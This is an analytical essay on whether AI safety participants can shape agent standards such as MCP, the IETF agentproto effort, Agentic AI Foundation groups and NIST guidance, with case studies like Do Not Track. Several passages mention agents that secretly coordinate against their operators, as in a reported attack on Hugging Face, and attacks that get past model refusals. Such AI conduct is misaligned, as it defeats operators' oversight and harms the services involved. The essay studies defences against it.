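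Railway track gauges are a similar case. North American railways used six gauges in the 1870s, but they settled on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, because some companies had merged into larger systems and the others cooperated. Spain has kept its own gauge, and Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for converting it.

The vendors also wanted this change. Removing sessions was among the features that developers requested most, because it made large deployments cheaper and more reliable. So the release shows that companies will accept disruption to get something they want. Nothing in MCP's history tests whether they would do the same for a safety clause that slows their products down.

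The same release did include smaller safety improvements. Earlier versions had recommended that a server prompt the user only while handling a request from that user's software. The maintainers made this a requirement, so that every prompt is tied to a request. They also changed how these prompts work, mainly for scale, and in at least one case this made human approval easier to build. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase explained that its server had never used sessions and so could not easily ask users to confirm an action. With the new method, it can ask before it deletes data or creates a project that costs money.

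The change created work for people other than those who decided on it. The Agentic AI Foundation warned that maintainers would have to update servers built around session numbers, and PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on advertising companies. As the number of independent implementers grows, such a change creates more work, and a smaller share of them have any contact with the people making the decision.

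The maintainers seem to know that they can't do this often. According to the release-candidate announcement, they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. MCP had no formal policy for removing features before this release, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026). The maintainers must now wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as deprecated, which tells developers to stop adopting it, and removing it. Old features can last much longer. In March 2025, when MCP was less than five months old, the maintainers replaced its original method of carrying messages over the web. The old method was still in the July 2026 version and will stay for at least another year, which means it will have remained in the protocol for at least 28 months after it was replaced.

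### A checklist for what sticks

The most useful question about any part of a protocol is how many independent parties would have to change it at the same time. Four kinds of choice are hard to change by this measure.

Identifiers are one early choice that tends to last, because other people store them and build on them. IPv4 addresses are the obvious example, and MCP has a small one. When the maintainers tidied up its error codes in July, they kept a block of numbers unchanged because existing software already used them, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

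Trust relations, the arrangements that determine whose word a service accepts, also tend to last. MCP's maintainers chose OAuth in March 2025, and every later revision has brought the protocol closer to how companies already use OAuth. The roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026), updated on 16 November, points out that this approach assumes a person with a browser is there to give consent, while the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent. That assumption remains even though the maintainers have rewritten much of MCP since March 2025.

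Defaults last because most people never change them. Email servers accepted unauthenticated messages by default, and a receiver that began rejecting them on its own would have lost legitimate mail. Any interface with many independent implementers is also hard to change, even if all of them would benefit, as happened with the coal wagons.

Other parts have been easier to change. MCP's maintainers have replaced or reworked the transport, the layer that carries messages between programs, twice in sixteen months. They also moved support for long-running tasks out of the core into an extension, an optional addition with its own version number. Optional fields are easy to add because old software can ignore them.

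However, these parts are just as easy to remove. MCP has optional labels for who a piece of content is for and how important it is. Most implementers haven't adopted them, and the November roadmap raises the possibility of dropping them. If a safety participant gets a clause accepted as an optional field, it may be removed in the same way. A core requirement is harder to get accepted but should last longer, particularly since July, when the maintainers began requiring a matching test before they finalise a change to the standard. A company can still leave the feature switched off, even if it is in the core.

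Applied to the four subjects that matter most for safety, the checklist gives different answers for different parts of each.

| Subject | Likely to stick | Easier to change later | MCP in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The form of an agent's identifier and who vouches for it | Extra details about the agent | Client software gives its own name and version; a working group on agent identity is forming |
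| Delegation | Whether a grant names both the user and the agent, and links to the grant it came from | The list of permissions | Authorisation still assumes that a person is present |
| Revocation | How long grants last by default; whether each has its own reference | The channel for announcing a withdrawal and the time limit for acting on it | Existing servers often rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens |
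| Audit records | The reference that links records of one job across companies | Log format, storage and retention | Shared names for tracing fields; MCP's own logging feature deprecated |

Identity and delegation most deserve early attention. MCP currently only recommends that client software identify itself, and the client supplies its own name and version. That is fine for fixing bugs, but if services start using the name to decide whom to trust, they will repeat email's mistake of trusting senders to identify themselves truthfully. The maintainers are already replacing separate registration with each authorisation server with a description that the client publishes at a web address. They have kept the old method for compatibility, so both will be in use for a while.

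The new working group plans to settle how an agent can reach a server under its own identity or on behalf of a user. It will draw on existing methods for exchanging one token for another and coordinate with the IETF groups on OAuth and software identity. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, though the roadmap is not a commitment and the work could slip. If the group chooses a token that names only the user, or only the agent, thousands of services may come to depend on it. To add the missing name later, many companies would have to change the software that issues tokens and the software that checks them at the same time. Adding a new permission, such as "may book but not pay", would be far easier.

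Only part of revocation can wait. An extension could add the full one-minute rule later by defining how to announce a withdrawal and how quickly services must respond. But nobody can withdraw a particular grant that has no reference of its own, and a fast announcement does little good if most servers accept a permanent key pasted into a settings file. The roadmap's planned identity work includes a way to prove that whoever presents a token also holds a matching secret key, which should make stolen tokens much less useful, but it does not include revocation. A safety participant could still ask for short default lifetimes and a unique reference on every grant while the group is choosing its tokens. These are small requests, and if the group accepts them, somebody else can add the one-minute rule years later.

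Audit records are the least urgent. In July the maintainers deprecated MCP's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for recording what software does. They also standardized the names of the fields that let engineers follow one request through several services. These fields give investigators a starting point, although engineers designed them for finding faults and a company can choose not to record them. Companies can improve the format, storage and tamper protection of their records later, largely on their own, but they can't reconstruct the link between two companies' records of a job if neither kept it at the time.

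## Count who is already doing the work

The case for working on agent standards depends partly on few safety people already doing it. Nobody keeps a list of them, so anyone who wants to check has to count indirectly, from records of who attends meetings, writes drafts, posts on mailing lists, sits on foundation boards or answers government consultations. These records identify people by employer, if at all. But people count as safety participants because of their reasons for taking part, which no record shows.

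A count of people from safety organisations would miss Peter Cihon, who argued early on that safety people should join standards bodies. He is now a senior adviser at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and NIST (2026) named him as the contact for its January request for information on agent security.

### Who was in the room in Vienna

The IETF publishes minutes, slides, mailing lists and attendance lists, so its agentproto meeting of 23 July 2026 is a good place to start counting. Eight people from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba presented the case for the proposed group.

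We can't tell from the IETF's draft minutes whether safety groups were absent. The minutes give few affiliations and include a warning to check the names. Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled them with an AI agent from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides.

The IETF's attendance list is more useful. It has 368 names, including about 30 people from Huawei, nearly 20 from Cisco and about 15 from China Mobile. Two people gave Anthropic as their affiliation, one gave OpenAI and three gave Google. Three came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and two from NIST. Civil society had a small presence, with two people from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy, and one from Consumers International. None of the affiliations is a well-known AI safety organisation.

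This is decent evidence that safety organisations didn't openly send anyone. It is weaker evidence that no safety participant attended, because 40 people gave no affiliation. Two others listed the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute, so a safety researcher could have registered under the department's name. Attendance also overstates involvement, since the minutes record remarks from about fifty people and none of the three attendees from Anthropic and OpenAI is among them.

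The people in the room wanted the work to happen. By a show of hands, 155 to 30 thought the need for interoperability was clear, and 158 to 30 thought the IETF was the right place. The votes for forming the group (154 to 51) and against its initial scope (124 to 38) look contradictory, but many people must have held both views. The question about forming a group drew 210 answers, counting those with no opinion. If everyone who answered the question about scope was among those 210, then at least

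154 + 124 − 210 = 68

people wanted the group and thought its scope was wrong. Steele confirmed during the meeting that anyone could propose changes to the charter, and somebody from MCP had already done so.

Several attendees raised safety concerns, although no safety organisation was visible at the meeting. The attendance list gives their employers. Pamela Dingle of Microsoft raised revocation, Altanai Bisht of Cisco Meraki objected to the exclusion of behavioural security, and Naveed Ihsanullah of the domain-name company Identity Digital asked about lasting ownership. Thomas Hardjono of MIT asked in the chat whether the group would deal with ownership as a way to assign legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

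The charter text in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) addressed some of these concerns before anyone spoke. It says that agents need identities separate from their users' so that a service can limit an agent to some of its user's permissions, audit its actions and revoke its access without revoking the user's. It also calls for a way to request confirmation before an agent acts. Bisht criticised the charter for excluding work to stop models from hallucinating, but the group could still use confirmation by the user to limit the damage. Bisht wanted the group to go further, with audit signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls.

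### What drafts and mailing lists would add

The IETF's public data make it fairly easy to count draft authors, which would show who does the writing. But the count would give too much weight to people whose proposals never advance, and it would miss reviewers such as Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin, who can change a draft without being one of its authors.

Mailing lists do include reviewers, but message counts are a poor measure of influence, and many people post from personal addresses. The archive of the W3C's community group on agent protocols lists eight subject lines for November 2025, mostly about meetings and a proposed new group. None mentions safety. This is weak evidence because it covers only one month, and a thread called "meeting summary" could contain a long argument about revocation. Somebody would have to read the messages and look up who sent them to find out whether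 a safety organisation had contributed.

### The foundation's members and its seats

The Agentic AI Foundation had 49 members before its first intake in February 2026, when it announced 97 more (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By 22 October it had 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Voting rights depend on the membership tier, so influence may not be widely shared despite the large membership.

| Tier | Annual fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Formal power |
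|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; limited to eight members and full | A guaranteed board seat each, and a seat each on the technical committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can stand for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Can nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

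The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the fees, and David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the board, described the technical committee in February. A safety organisation that wanted a board seat would have to pay $200,000 and then win an election against companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. Most would join as associates. The foundation announced 158 new members between May and October, and 51 of them, about a third, were associates. These included Consumer Reports, announced in May; Stanford University and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on digital rights, announced in August; and NIST, announced in October. None of the new associates in these announcements is a well-known AI safety organisation.

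Even so, at least one safety organisation takes part. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told NIST that it belonged to working groups on agent governance at the foundation. It isn't on the lists of new members announced from May onwards, so anyone relying on those would miss it. The claim that the foundation has no safety people is therefore false, though it may have few.

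A count of board seats leaves out the influence of maintainers. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, says the technical committee reviews projects that want to join the foundation. MCP's maintainers decide its wording. One of them is Paul Carleton of Anthropic, who was also on the attendance list in Vienna. According to Nalley, Carleton had publicly explained how attackers can trick MCP users into granting unauthorised access. Being a maintainer doesn't give him a board seat, but he probably has more say over the wording of an authorisation clause than most board members.

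The foundation also has seven working groups, on subjects including identity and trust, security and privacy, and traceability. Nalley says they are open to every level of membership, although platinum and gold members chair them, so an associate can argue for a clause there without paying anything. But the groups send their proposals to the board and the technical committee, where associates have no vote.

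### Who answered NIST

Safety organisations are easier to find in government consultations. In a request for information, NIST asked how to secure AI agents against outside attack, and also about models that cause harm by pursuing misaligned objectives even though nobody has tampered with them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments. The comments it links to have file numbers as high as 535, which suggests several hundred submissions, though some numbers may belong to duplicates or to files that NIST never posted. NIST consulted separately on its paper about agent identity.

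Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft responded to questions from the renamed American safety institute. So did the Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that develop the most capable models, and several organisations outside the big developers, including the Partnership on AI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the AI Policy Network, and research groups at Princeton and MIT. Wallsten and Lam list about 70 respondents, none of which is another government's safety institute.

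Their list is a selection, and it leaves out at least two relevant groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Integrity Institute. The Integrity Institute's members work on harms from online platforms and sent their own *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. A fair count would have to cover the whole docket.

A response to a consultation is weaker evidence of involvement than regular work in a group, because one person can write it and never return to the subject. But it may still have an effect. Wallsten and Lam argue that NIST's voluntary guidance rarely stays voluntary in practice. Courts may use it to judge whether a company was negligent, government buyers may put it in contracts, and insurers may ask for it. A few weeks spent on a good response could therefore influence what companies build, and would take much less effort than joining a working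 group.

### Neglected topics and neglected venues

The topics discussed in a neglected venue aren't necessarily neglected. A venue is neglected if few people who care about severe harm take part in it, whereas a topic is neglected if few people press for it in any venue that could act on it. The Vienna meeting looks neglected as a venue, but revocation isn't neglected as a topic, since a Microsoft employee raised it and the charter already gave it as a reason for separate agent identities.

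The counterfactual impact of a safety participant depends on the topic. Suppose a revocation clause has a 60% chance of getting into a standard without a safety participant and a 65% chance with one, a gain of five percentage points. If a clause on lasting ownership has a 10% chance without help and a 25% chance with it, the same effort adds fifteen points. These numbers are illustrative, and a funder can't infer the real ones from the absence of a safety participant at a meeting.

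The best argument against sending safety people is that security and identity engineers already want most of the same clauses, and their employers will pay for the work. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST widely agreed that security concerns were holding back the adoption of agents. A company that wants to sell agents to banks therefore has a commercial reason to make them easier to control.

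The responses that Wallsten and Lam summarise support this. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others want agents to have verifiable identities, narrow permissions, and revocation that works at machine speed. Respondents most often recommended least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), isolation, and controls while the agent runs. Docusign warned about an agent that renews a million-dollar contract with no human checkpoint. The Future of Life Institute said that many of the topics it raised already had support in the industry working groups it had joined.

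Some of this work also helps with misaligned agents, even when the engineers mainly fear hackers. The Frontier Model Forum, CrowdStrike and others asked for at least one layer of enforcement outside the model that applies fixed rules. They don't trust a model to refuse bad instructions, and CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited attacks that got past such defences more than 90% of the time. Like the hard limits that South and colleagues favour, an outside layer doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do.

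Anthropic (2026) also called NIST's questions urgent. Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an agent had permission and still caused harm. So AI companies do sometimes raise problems that go beyond ordinary computer security. It is harder to tell from a consultation whether they would support a clause that made their own products slower or more expensive, because they can agree with a principle there without giving anything up.

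The table sorts the main concerns by who pressed them in Vienna or in the responses to NIST. The last column is a judgement, and a full reading of the docket could change it.

| Concern | Who already presses for it | How neglected it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Okta and other identity companies; Dingle of Microsoft | Not neglected |
| Least privilege and isolation | Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat, Cognition AI and many others | Not neglected |
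| Audit records | Splunk, the Partnership on AI, CSET | Not neglected, though respondents consider current methods immature |
| Human approval | Docusign, ServiceNow, Intuit, Okta | Not neglected for costly business decisions |
| A lasting, responsible owner | Ihsanullah of Identity Digital; Hardjono of MIT | Few advocates, and no clear home at the IETF |
| Signals that reveal misuse | Bisht of Cisco Meraki | One advocate in Vienna, and mostly outside the charter |
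| Agents that secretly work together | None visible | Neglected |
| Harm to people outside the transaction | None visible, apart from the question about legal liability | Largely neglected |

A topic can have many advocates but no neutral ones. Wallsten and Lam note that several companies want their own approach to agent identity to become the foundation for everyone else's. Whichever design NIST chooses will give its maker a lasting advantage. They don't think capture by one company is a major problem yet, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry. But only one respondent, an app developers' trade association called ACT, warned directly that rules designed around the largest companies could shut out small ones. A safety participant would add little by telling the group that identity matters, but because they have no product to sell, they could help compare the designs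 if they understood them as well as the vendors do.

Secret cooperation between agents has no visible advocate, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another. NIST asked about misaligned objectives, but none of the most common requests that Wallsten and Lam list deals specifically with agents that coordinate against their operators. Individual responses may go further. The commercial reason for the gap is fairly clear, since companies that buy identity products worry mostly about intruders and careless employees. There may also be a technical reason, since nobody has shown that a protocol clause would reveal secret cooperation, especially if the agents communicate outside the protocol, as they did in that attack. Researchers need to work out how to write such a clause before it's useful to send a delegate to a working group on this topic.

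Lasting ownership is a better candidate for standards work because it has few advocates and a named owner could have saved days in the Hugging Face case. It is also concrete enough to draft. A standard could require that every agent's identity lead to a person or company that remains responsible after the session ends and the credentials expire. Ihsanullah and Hardjono have already asked for something similar, so a newcomer should first find out whether either is drafting it.

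## Judge whether a newcomer can change the text

To add a clause on lasting ownership to an agent standard, a newcomer would need agreement from different people depending on the venue. The companies that write most of the standards also decide whether to implement them, so voting rules matter less than they seem to.

### Who decides in each venue

Chairs of IETF working groups are supposed to judge rough consensus by weighing objections instead of counting supporters, according to guidance Pete Resnick wrote for the IETF in 2014. A group has to address every serious technical objection, though it may reject one after considering it. So a group with a hundred people in favour and five against might not have rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has addressed.

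A newcomer who finds a real flaw in an IETF draft, such as a way for an agent to keep using authority that somebody has withdrawn, can hold up the draft until the group answers the point. This helps much less with a clause that would be useful but that the protocol works without, because leaving it out isn't a technical error. IETF participants also like to see running code, meaning software that already does what a draft describes, so a newcomer with a working prototype is in a better position than one with a well-argued email.

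Working groups at the W3C look for consensus too, but paying members have a formal say at the end. When a group finishes a draft, the W3C publishes it as a Candidate Recommendation so companies can try implementing it. If that goes well, the draft becomes a Proposed Recommendation and goes to the W3C's Advisory Committee for endorsement, according to the National Law Review. Each member organisation has one representative on the committee. For most of the W3C's history, its director, Tim Berners-Lee, then made the decision and could overrule objections. Since 2023, the W3C's staff have made most of these decisions, and a council settles formal objections. None of this applies yet to the W3C's work on agents, which is still in community groups.

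In a foundation project such as MCP, anyone can propose a change in public, but it advances only if maintainers take it up. A newcomer who persuades the right maintainer might get a clause accepted within months. If the maintainers aren't interested, the newcomer probably has few other options, because the foundation's technical committee doesn't decide the wording.

### Why companies usually get their way

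Following a standard's development takes a lot of time. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) reports 118,537 emails to 335 IETF mailing lists in 2020, plus 256 interim meetings between the three main ones. A large company can pay several people to follow whatever affects its products, but a volunteer can follow one or two lists and may still miss the meeting where the group settles the wording.

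The same study covers who wrote the IETF's published documents, called RFCs. In 2020, about 12% of authors worked for Cisco and 7% for Huawei. Academics made up 13.6% and consultants 2%, and most of the others came from industry. The ten largest affiliations accounted for 35.4% of authors, up from 25.6% in 2001.

Newcomers do get documents published at the IETF. In recent years around 30% of RFC authors had never written one before. But they usually had an experienced co-author, since most RFCs had at least one author with more than ten years at the IETF. Junior authors also heard from fewer senior contributors. Nearly 55% of junior authors received messages from fewer than ten senior contributors, while nearly 65% of senior authors received messages from more than ten. These figures cover only people whose documents were published, so we can't tell from them how many newcomers tried and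 gave up.

Companies also tend to write the first draft. The request for the agentproto meeting, which the IETF published in June 2026, named nine proponents. Six gave company email addresses, three of them at Huawei. The proponents supplied a draft charter and listed seven technical drafts before any working group existed. Someone who arrives later has to persuade people to change a text that its authors have already spent months on.

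The greatest power companies have is to ignore a standard, since nobody has to deploy an RFC. The agentproto proponents evidently know this, because they wrote in their request that they want to define building blocks that open-source projects such as MCP and A2A can adopt. If the maintainers of those projects don't want the building blocks, the IETF can still publish them, but very little will happen. A company seldom has to use this power openly. If its engineer mentions in a meeting that the company won't build a feature, the others have a good reason to drop it.

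### Catastrophic risk in NIST's framework

Unlike the other venues, NIST has its own staff write the text after consulting outsiders, who have no vote, and no company can veto it. The clearest case of safety people trying to change a text written this way is the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress asked for in 2020. It is guidance for organisations that develop or use AI, so it is closer to the safety practices Cihon wrote about than to MCP.

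Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIST to address the risk of global catastrophes in their first response, sent in September 2021, according to CITRIS's *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*. NIST's concept paper later that year mentioned catastrophic risks to society and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems".

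In April 2022, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that the first full draft had nothing clearly corresponding to the passage, and asked NIST to put it back. They argued that the idea was not new to NIST, because an older NIST guide to assessing the risks of information systems already had a rating for "catastrophic" effects.

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) also wrote text that NIST could use. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to draft detailed guidance on catastrophic risk itself. They kept their proposals small and separate so that NIST could accept one and reject another. The proposals covered unintended uses and misuse, catastrophic risk, human rights, and the reporting of risks and incidents.

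For catastrophic risk, they added a list of warning signs under "high" on NIST's existing impact scale, which runs from "very low" to "very high". The signs included that a single weakness might cause several essential services to fail at once, that people might put a system to many high-impact uses beyond the intended one, that it might help to improve advanced AI systems, and that a badly specified goal might do great harm. They also told companies not to ignore a severe scenario just because they couldn't yet estimate its probability.

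NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023. When a system's risks are unacceptable, for example because catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them (quoted in Newman, 2023, *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*). The Berkeley group had asked NIST to include harms to society and the environment, and the framework also calls for organisations to record possible effects on society and the planet.

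This is more than most outsiders get into a government document, but it commits companies to very little. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation may accept. A company that follows it still judges for itself whether a catastrophic risk is present. The month after the framework's release, Barrett and colleagues wrote in a revision of their paper that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They don't seem to have got the detail they wanted. According to UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST Request for Information Related to the AI Executive Order*, Berkeley researchers published their own guidance for general-purpose AI in November 2023, after more than a year's work with feedback from over 100 people.

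The Berkeley group may have influenced the final text, but it is hard to tell how much. The timing fits, since NIST's concept paper took up catastrophic risk after the group's first submission, and the final framework mentioned it again after the group complained about the draft. But Chaudhari, in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, urged much the same thing, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute argued at a NIST workshop for identifying risks early. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. Newman, one of the Berkeley group, wrote an article on the day of the release in which she claimed no credit for the sentence about stopping.

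The group plausibly raised the chance that the framework would mention catastrophic risk at all, though nobody can measure by how much. This took sustained effort, and Barrett wrote during the consultation that the framework and related standards were his main focus. The result may not last, because NIST is now revising the framework.

### Do Not Track

The Do Not Track case is more worrying for a safety participant, because the outsiders did get to write the text. A user who didn't want companies to follow their activity from site to site would change a browser setting, and the browser would add a short signal to every request it sent. The W3C set up a working group in 2011 to standardise this.

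The group wrote one document about the signal and another about what a website should do on receiving it. Privacy advocates were well placed to influence the second, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019). It lists two people from the Center for Democracy & Technology and two from Google among its editors over the years. The first had editors from Adobe and Apple.

The Do Not Track signal was largely ready by 2013, and all the major browsers eventually supported it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The problem was that the signal sent websites the user's preference but couldn't make them act on it. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) leaves it to other documents to define what a site must do to comply. Under the same specification, browsers had to leave the signal off unless the user had deliberately turned it on, which ought to have made it easier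 for advertisers to accept.

They didn't accept it. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which sets privacy rules for online advertisers, left the group in September 2013. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, recalls that some sites, such as Twitter, honoured the signal at first and later stopped. No regulator punished a site for ignoring it.

The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because adoption had not gone ahead (Jia, 2019). Neither document became a W3C standard. A proposed explanation was that too few W3C members had been willing to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer, the W3C's strategy lead, suggested saying instead that too few sites had been willing.

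So privacy advocates spent years on the text, browsers shipped the feature, and users got almost nothing. The companies that would have had to change made money from tracking, and although they had every opportunity to take part in the W3C's process, they had no reason to comply. Global Privacy Control, a similar but later signal, has done better in California, where the law requires many businesses to honour it. Legal backing seems to have mattered more than the signal's design.

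A service that earned money from an agent's activity could ignore a revocation notice just as websites ignored Do Not Track.

### Three shorter precedents

In 2014 the IETF formally declared that pervasive monitoring, or very large-scale surveillance of internet traffic, is an attack that protocol designers should counter where possible. Edward Snowden had disclosed government surveillance the year before. Stephen Farrell, who questioned the agentproto proposal in July 2026, wrote the statement with Hannes Tschofenig. Encryption became far more common in the following years, and newer protocols such as QUIC have it built in.

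The Internet Research Task Force, a research body linked to the IETF, has had a group on human rights since 2015. The group published questions for protocol designers on subjects such as privacy and censorship, and volunteers used them to review drafts. It published fuller guidelines in 2024. IETF working groups don't have to follow them, and it is hard to identify a widely used protocol that changed because of a review.

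The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lost a fight at the W3C in 2017 over a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video. It had asked for a promise that companies wouldn't sue security researchers who got around the protection. The W3C approved the standard without that promise, by 108 votes to 57 with 20 abstentions, and the foundation resigned. The main browsers had already supported the technology for years, so a different vote might not have changed much.

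### What predicts that companies use a specification

These cases might be unusual, so a larger sample is useful. McQuistin and colleagues tried to work out statistically why companies deploy some internet specifications (RFCs) and ignore others. They began with 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 that experts had already labelled as successfully deployed or not. For 155 of these, they could add data on the authors, the drafts and the emails about them. They then trained models to predict the label and tested each model on RFCs it hadn't seen.

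Given one deployed RFC and one that wasn't deployed, the paper's best model picked the deployed one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model using an earlier set of features, taken from the documents alone, was right about 62% of the time on the same RFCs.

An RFC was more likely to be deployed if it replaced an older one, had no established competitor, or was soon cited by other RFCs. Deployment was also more likely when only the two ends of a connection had to change, and less likely when the whole internet might have to. Deployed RFCs had more requirement words per page, such as MUST and SHOULD, but that count also includes MAY and OPTIONAL, so it isn't evidence that strict rules help adoption.

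Who wrote an RFC seemed to matter less. Neither an academic author nor one from Cisco made a significant difference to deployment. This is mildly good news for outsiders, although few of the labelled RFCs can have come from groups like theirs. A measure of security had no significant link with deployment either, so a safety participant can't assume that companies will adopt something because it is more secure.

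There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. McQuistin and colleagues tested 48 features and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it no more than 10% of the time. Fourteen features passed that test, but about five would be expected to pass by chance. Some of the links could also run the other way, since engineers may cite an RFC because companies have already started to use it. The labels apply to whole specifications, while a safety participant usually cares about one clause. Do Not Track would also have been hard to label, because browsers deployed it but websites didn't.

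Even so, the results fit the cases, and they suggest that a clause in the next version of MCP or OAuth has better prospects than a new safety protocol. A named owner for each agent also looks easier to get than fast revocation, because only the agent's operator and the service the agent contacts have to support the name.

### What the successes share

The table compares the five cases on three things that seem to have helped. The ratings are judgements.

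| Case | Shock from outside | Technical contributors | Allies among those who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive monitoring, IETF | Strong | Yes | Yes | A lasting policy, and much more encryption |
| Catastrophic risk, NIST | Weak until ChatGPT, two months before release | Yes | Less important, since the text is voluntary | A strong sentence with little detail |
| Human rights reviews, IRTF | Some | Some | Few | Guidelines that nobody has to follow |
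| Do Not Track, W3C | Some pressure from regulators | Yes | Browsers, but not advertisers | No adopted standard |
| Copy protection, W3C | None | Yes | Few | Standard approved without the promise |

Technical contributors took part in almost every case, including the failures, so expertise looks necessary but far from sufficient. A shock helps because it gives companies a reason to want the change. After the Snowden leaks, the big internet companies had angry customers and an interest in encrypting their traffic. That case differs from Do Not Track mainly because the companies that did the work also gained from it.

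In 2026, a clause on lasting ownership falls somewhere between the two. The attack on Hugging Face was a recent shock. Services that receive agents would benefit from the clause, and they could turn away agents that carry no name. But companies that operate agents might resist because they would take on more liability. A safety participant would do better to recruit a few large services first than to argue for the clause alone in a working group.

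### How much credit an outsider can claim

Although the statement on pervasive monitoring is the most successful case, it is also the weakest evidence for sending safety people into standards bodies. Farrell and Tschofenig, the internet engineers who wrote it, were already experienced IETF participants, and many of their colleagues were furious about the surveillance. The IETF would probably have published something very similar without any campaigners. Safety people may likewise make little difference to a clause on agents that Okta or Microsoft already wants.

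A success therefore proves less than it seems to. Imagine a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign had any influence on a text. If it did, the clause had an 80% chance of getting in, and if it didn't, the chance was 50%. The clause gets in. The funder should now put the chance that the campaign had influence at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

That is only a little higher than before. Even a campaign with influence often wins a clause that would have been adopted anyway. In this example, influence raises the number of successes from 50 in 100 to 80 in 100, so it made the difference in 30 of the 80. Given a 0.62 chance that this campaign had influence, the chance that it made the difference is about 0.62 × 30/80, or 23%. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the clause had a fair chance without help.

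People also remember successes better. If twenty groups try to change a standard and five succeed, the true success rate is 25%. But if somebody writes up four of the successes and only three of the fifteen failures, a reader who looks for precedents will find four successes in seven attempts, or 57%. Do Not Track and the fight over copy protection are well known because they were long and public, while a person who posted to a mailing list for six months, got polite replies and gave up has left almost no trace.

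The IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists, so a researcher can often find out who first proposed a sentence and who objected to it. This reduces the uncertainty a little, but the researcher still can't tell whether a security engineer was about to propose the same sentence. A newcomer could provide better evidence by asking several experienced participants, before starting, how likely a particular clause was to get in without the newcomer's help, and publishing their answers. None of the five cases has a record like that.

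## Compare the standards calendar with the pace of AI

A newcomer who can change a standard still has to do so in time. Critics of standards work say formal bodies take years to agree on a standard, and by then companies will have deployed very different agents. The records of the IETF and the European standards bodies mostly support this criticism, although companies often use a standard long before it's official.

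### How long formal standards take

McQuistin and colleagues found that in 2001 the IETF's median RFC came out 469 days after its first draft. By 2020 the median had risen to 1,170 days, a little over three years. Both figures exclude abandoned drafts.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined an earlier slowdown in standard setting at the IETF, between 1993 and 2003. He compared documents meant to become standards with similar ones that were only informational or experimental, where companies had less to fight over. He also estimated the commercial stakes in each working group from how many of its participants came from companies. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard as business moved onto the internet. This is a bad sign for agent standards, since several companies already want their own agent identity design to become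 the standard.

Standards work closely related to the delegation clauses has also been slow. The IETF's method for exchanging one access token for another took about five years to go from the working group's first draft to publication in January 2020. MCP's new identity group plans to draw on that method.

But a standard can take effect before it is published. MCP's maintainers built their first authorisation framework on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, when it was still an IETF draft. Facebook was carrying most of its traffic over QUIC, a newer way of moving data across the internet, months before the IETF published it in May 2021. A clause can therefore take effect once a few large companies have settled on a draft, but only if they want it. Both of these designs improved the companies' products.

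Standards that support a law have taken even longer. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has officially cited such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. Six months later the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote so that the main standards could be ready by the end of 2026. Even if they meet that target, the standards will be more than a year and a half late.

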